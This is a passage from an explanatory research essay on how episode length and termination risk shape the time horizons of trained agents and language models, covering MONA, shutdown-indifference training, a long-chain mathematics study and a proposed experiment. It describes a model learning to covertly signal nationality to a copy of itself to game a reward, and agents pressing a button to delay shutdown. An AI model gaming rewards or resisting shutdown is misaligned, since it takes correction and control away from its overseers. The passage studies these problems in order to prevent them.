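The training horizon therefore affects what models learn to do, but it doesn't limit how far ahead they can act. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs. MONA removes the reward for multi-step schemes, but a model could still carry one out because of a character it acquired elsewhere.

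How the overseer judges each step also matters. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision. Because the reward then depended on the later outcome, the model learned to signal nationality to the copy, even though its own horizon was still a single step.

A model trained with MONA cannot learn a good long-term strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which experts at first took for a blunder when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. They do not recommend MONA for current systems.

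### What happens when the limit is lifted?

All of these experiments tested models on the kind of task they had trained on. To see what could happen on a different kind, suppose an agent trains in episodes with a 5% chance of ending after each step. It can choose 10 points after 5 steps or 30 points after 50. On average the first option is worth 7.7 points and the second 2.3, so the agent learns to take the 10 points. The developer then gives it the same choice in a task that cannot end early.

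An agent that has learned to discount by 5% per step in every situation will still take the 10 points. An agent that weights all reward equally, but watches for signs of how much time is left, will wait for the 30. Both made the same choices and earned the same rewards in training, so the reward could not have favoured one over the other. A third agent might estimate the hazard from its own survival and grow more patient the longer the task goes on.

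| What the agent has learned | Limit lifted, and the agent is told | Limit lifted without notice | Shorter limit, and the agent is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| To discount everywhere | Stays impatient | Stays impatient | No change |
| To read cues of the time left | Becomes patient at once | Stays impatient | Hurries more |
| To estimate the hazard from survival | Becomes patient gradually | Becomes patient gradually | No change at first |

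A developer can encourage an agent to use cues about when a task will end by varying the chance of termination at each step and announcing it. Suppose the agent chooses between 10 points now and 20 points ten steps later. The later reward is worth about 18 points if the chance of termination is 1% per step, but only about 7 if it is 10%, so the agent should wait only in the first case. An agent with a fixed discount rate would choose wrongly in one of the two cases, so training would push it to use the announcement. DeepSeek's effort levels should have this effect, because the penalty per token changes with the level and the model is told which level applies.

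The little evidence on language models suggests that they respond to cues about how much room they have left. Claude Sonnet 4.5's "context anxiety", a tendency to hurry when it seemed to be running out of context, went away when Cognition raised its stated limit. A model that discounted everywhere would have kept hurrying. This evidence comes from one engineering report about one model.

Ayoub and colleagues got shorter answers from their models by discounting reward, but this result is harder to interpret. The models kept answering briefly in evaluations, where no discount applied. However, nobody told them the discount had been removed, so an agent of either of the first two kinds would have done the same.

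Short episodes also need not produce a short horizon in the first place, as Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot showed.

### Do longer tasks need patience or ability?

A model may also fail on a longer task because it lacks the ability to do it. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (*H1*, 2025) trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, on chains of grade-school mathematics problems in which each answer supplies a number for the next problem. They rewarded the model only if its final answer was right, and gradually lengthened the chains from one problem to five.

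The skill carried over to chains longer than those in training. After training on chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6% of four-problem chains, up from 6.7%. After training on chains of up to four, it solved 9.2% of five-problem chains, up from 3.6%. Training on five-problem chains then raised this only to 9.8%, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came from training on shorter chains. Starting with five-problem chains did not help, because the model so rarely reached a correct final answer that it had little to learn from.

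The model also solved fewer long chains than a constant error rate would predict. Before this training, it solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.8% of three-problem chains, but it solved 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of earlier results.

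None of this measures patience, because the model never had to choose between an earlier and a later reward. But it matters for predicting behaviour on a year-long project, because a model that abandons the project in its third month may be discounting later rewards or may have lost track of what it was doing. More training on long chains would help only if it had lost track.

### Can training make an agent indifferent to how long it lasts?

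Another approach shapes the agent's preferences about when the episode ends and leaves its patience unchanged. Elliott Thornley and others have proposed it as a way to keep agents from resisting shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains the condition these preferences must meet, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. An agent that meets it may prefer six coins to four in a 20-step episode, but it has no preference between any 20-step episode and any 10-step one.

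Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this with a reward function that, roughly, gives less reward for an episode length the more often the agent has already chosen it. They scored the agents on neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length, and usefulness, which is how well the agent does given the length of the episode. Suppose an agent can collect at most two coins in a short episode, or six if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent would always press the button. A fully neutral and useful agent would press it half the time, and would collect all six coins when it did and both coins when it did not. In small grid worlds, the trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

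Such an agent could still be very patient. In a long episode, it might pass up one coin now for three at the end, even if it had no preference for a long episode over a short one. Wanting to last and valuing later rewards are therefore separate traits, at least in principle, although the risk of death links them in animals. The grid-world results do not show whether agents would remain indifferent to episode length in a task much longer than any in training.

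### Where does the comparison with evolution break down?

The Price equation suggests that training and natural selection change the frequency of traits in a similar way, but the two processes treat time differently. This makes it risky to predict a model's horizon from what biologists know about mortality. The following comparisons are inferences from how the two processes work, and researchers have not tested most of them on trained models.

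After an animal dies, its descendants can still benefit from resources it leaves behind, whereas no reward counts after an episode terminates. But the model survives termination, so it can still learn from a mistake that ended the episode. The nearest equivalent to death is a developer discarding the network, as happens to the worst fifth of learners in population-based training.

In a growing population, early offspring are worth more because they start having offspring of their own sooner. Reward does not multiply like this. A point earned at step 10 adds as much to an undiscounted total as a point earned at step 1,000. This is also why a hazard that threatens everyone equally can cancel out in evolution but not in training, where an extra 5% chance of termination always lowers the expected value of later reward.

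A partial exception occurs when short answers reach the early training batches first, as at DeepSeek. These answers can affect the model sooner, much as early breeding helps a lineage in a growing population. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model's preference for brevity always comes from its reward.

Finally, natural selection acts on whole organisms, while gradient training adjusts one network and can give different amounts of credit to actions in the same episode. MONA depends on this, because it gives an earlier step no credit for a later decision. Natural selection cannot separate the actions in an animal's life this way. Language models also learn from human text before they receive any reward, so they may acquire attitudes to time from people who expected to live for decades. A few thousand short episodes may do little to change those attitudes.

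### What experiment could settle the question?

Researchers could train copies of one language model with different termination hazards but the same average episode length, so that every copy gets about the same amount of practice. They could then offer the copies choices in a task with no termination hazard. A text game would suit this test because the experimenter could tell the model plainly that the game cannot end early.

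Suppose four copies of an agent play episodes that last 50 turns on average. The first copy's episodes have a 2% chance of ending on each turn. The second copy's episodes always last exactly 50 turns. For the third copy, half of the episodes have a 10% chance of ending on each turn and the other half have a 1.1% chance, with nothing to indicate which kind an episode is. The fourth copy receives any reward still due when its episode stops, so it faces no collection risk.

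During training, each copy would choose on the first turn between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The experimenter would then stop the learning, announce that the game can no longer end early, and measure the smallest number of delayed points each copy would accept instead of 10 points now. The table shows these numbers if the copies kept the discounting that suited their training.

| Delay in turns | Constant 2% hazard | Always 50 turns | Hidden mixture of hazards | No collection risk |
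|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.1 | 10 | 13.0 | 10 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10 | 21.7 | 10 |
| 40 | 22.4 | 10 | 30.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 75.4 | No amount is enough | 61.1 | 10 |

If the copies rely on cues instead, they should all require just over 10 points at every delay. If they are all equally impatient, the cause is probably something they shared, such as human text. The most informative result would be the reversal between the second and fourth columns, which a general habit of hurrying would not produce. The copy with the hidden mixture should be less patient than the copy with the constant hazard at delays of up to 40 turns, but more patient at 100.

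The experimenter should also measure each copy's patience before training, swap the order of the options, and check that the copy understands the announcement. A second test could announce a 20% hazard, which should make a model that uses the announcement less willing to wait but leave a model with a fixed discount rate unchanged. A third could continue the game past turn 200 without any announcement and keep making new offers. A model that judges the hazard by its own survival should then need less and less extra reward to wait.
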